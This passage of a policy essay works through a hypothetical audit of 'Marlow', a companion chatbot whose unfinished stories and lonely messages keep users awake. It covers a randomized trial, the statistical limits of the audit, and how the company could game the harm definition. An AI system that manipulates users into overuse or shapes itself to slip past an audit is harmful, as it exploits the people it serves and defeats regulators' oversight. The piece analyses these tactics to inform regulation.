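| Legal protection | Reasonable care in general | "Any presumption of reasonable care applies only to a harm, version and period that the auditor tested." |

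Lawmakers must also decide how much loss of control to allow. They decide that Marlow fails if its features raise the share of people who lose control by more than 3 percentage points.

The auditor uses the company's records to decide which features to investigate, then recruits 2,000 adult volunteers and asks each to choose a bedtime. Half, chosen at random, use Marlow as sold, while the others use a version without the unfinished stories and lonely messages.

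After 60 days, 27% of the first group and 18% of the second have lost control. The difference is 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5.4 to 12.6, so Marlow fails. The company can remove the features and apply again. In the meantime, the certificate lists the failure beside the good privacy result.

Each new clause matters here. Without the company's records, the auditor might not have known which features to switch off. If the auditor had tested only the model, the lonely messages would not have appeared. If the company had been able to negotiate the scope, it could have proposed a one-week test, which would have been too short to record ten late nights.

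#### What would still slip through

Some harmful products would pass by chance. If the features' true effect were 4 points, a test with 1,000 people in each group would give a result below the limit about 29% of the time. With 10,000 people in each group, that would fall to about 4%, but the audit would cost far more.

A product can also pass an accurate test because the limit allows some harm. If Marlow had 10 million adult users and its features raised loss of control by 2 percentage points, it would still pass, even though about 200,000 more people would regularly stay up later than they intended.

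The company could change its design to suit the definition. Marlow might let people go to bed on time but persuade them to spend their afternoons with it instead of with their friends. It might suggest a bedtime of 2 a.m. when people first sign up, so that fewer of them go past it. The auditor is allowed to add tests for these tricks, but can only test for the ones it has thought of.

The volunteers may also differ from the people Marlow harms most. Someone who already talks to it all night may not join a study that could take away their favorite features. A 60-day study would also miss an effect that appears only after six months. The incident clause could reveal some of these harms, but people rarely report lost sleep or a neglected friendship to a regulator.

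A general-purpose assistant might escape altogether, since lawmakers would face the same difficulty as California's in deciding which chatbots count as companions.

The limit is still a political choice. If the company persuaded lawmakers to raise it from 3 points to 10, Marlow could keep its unfinished stories and lonely messages and still pass the same audit with a result of 9.
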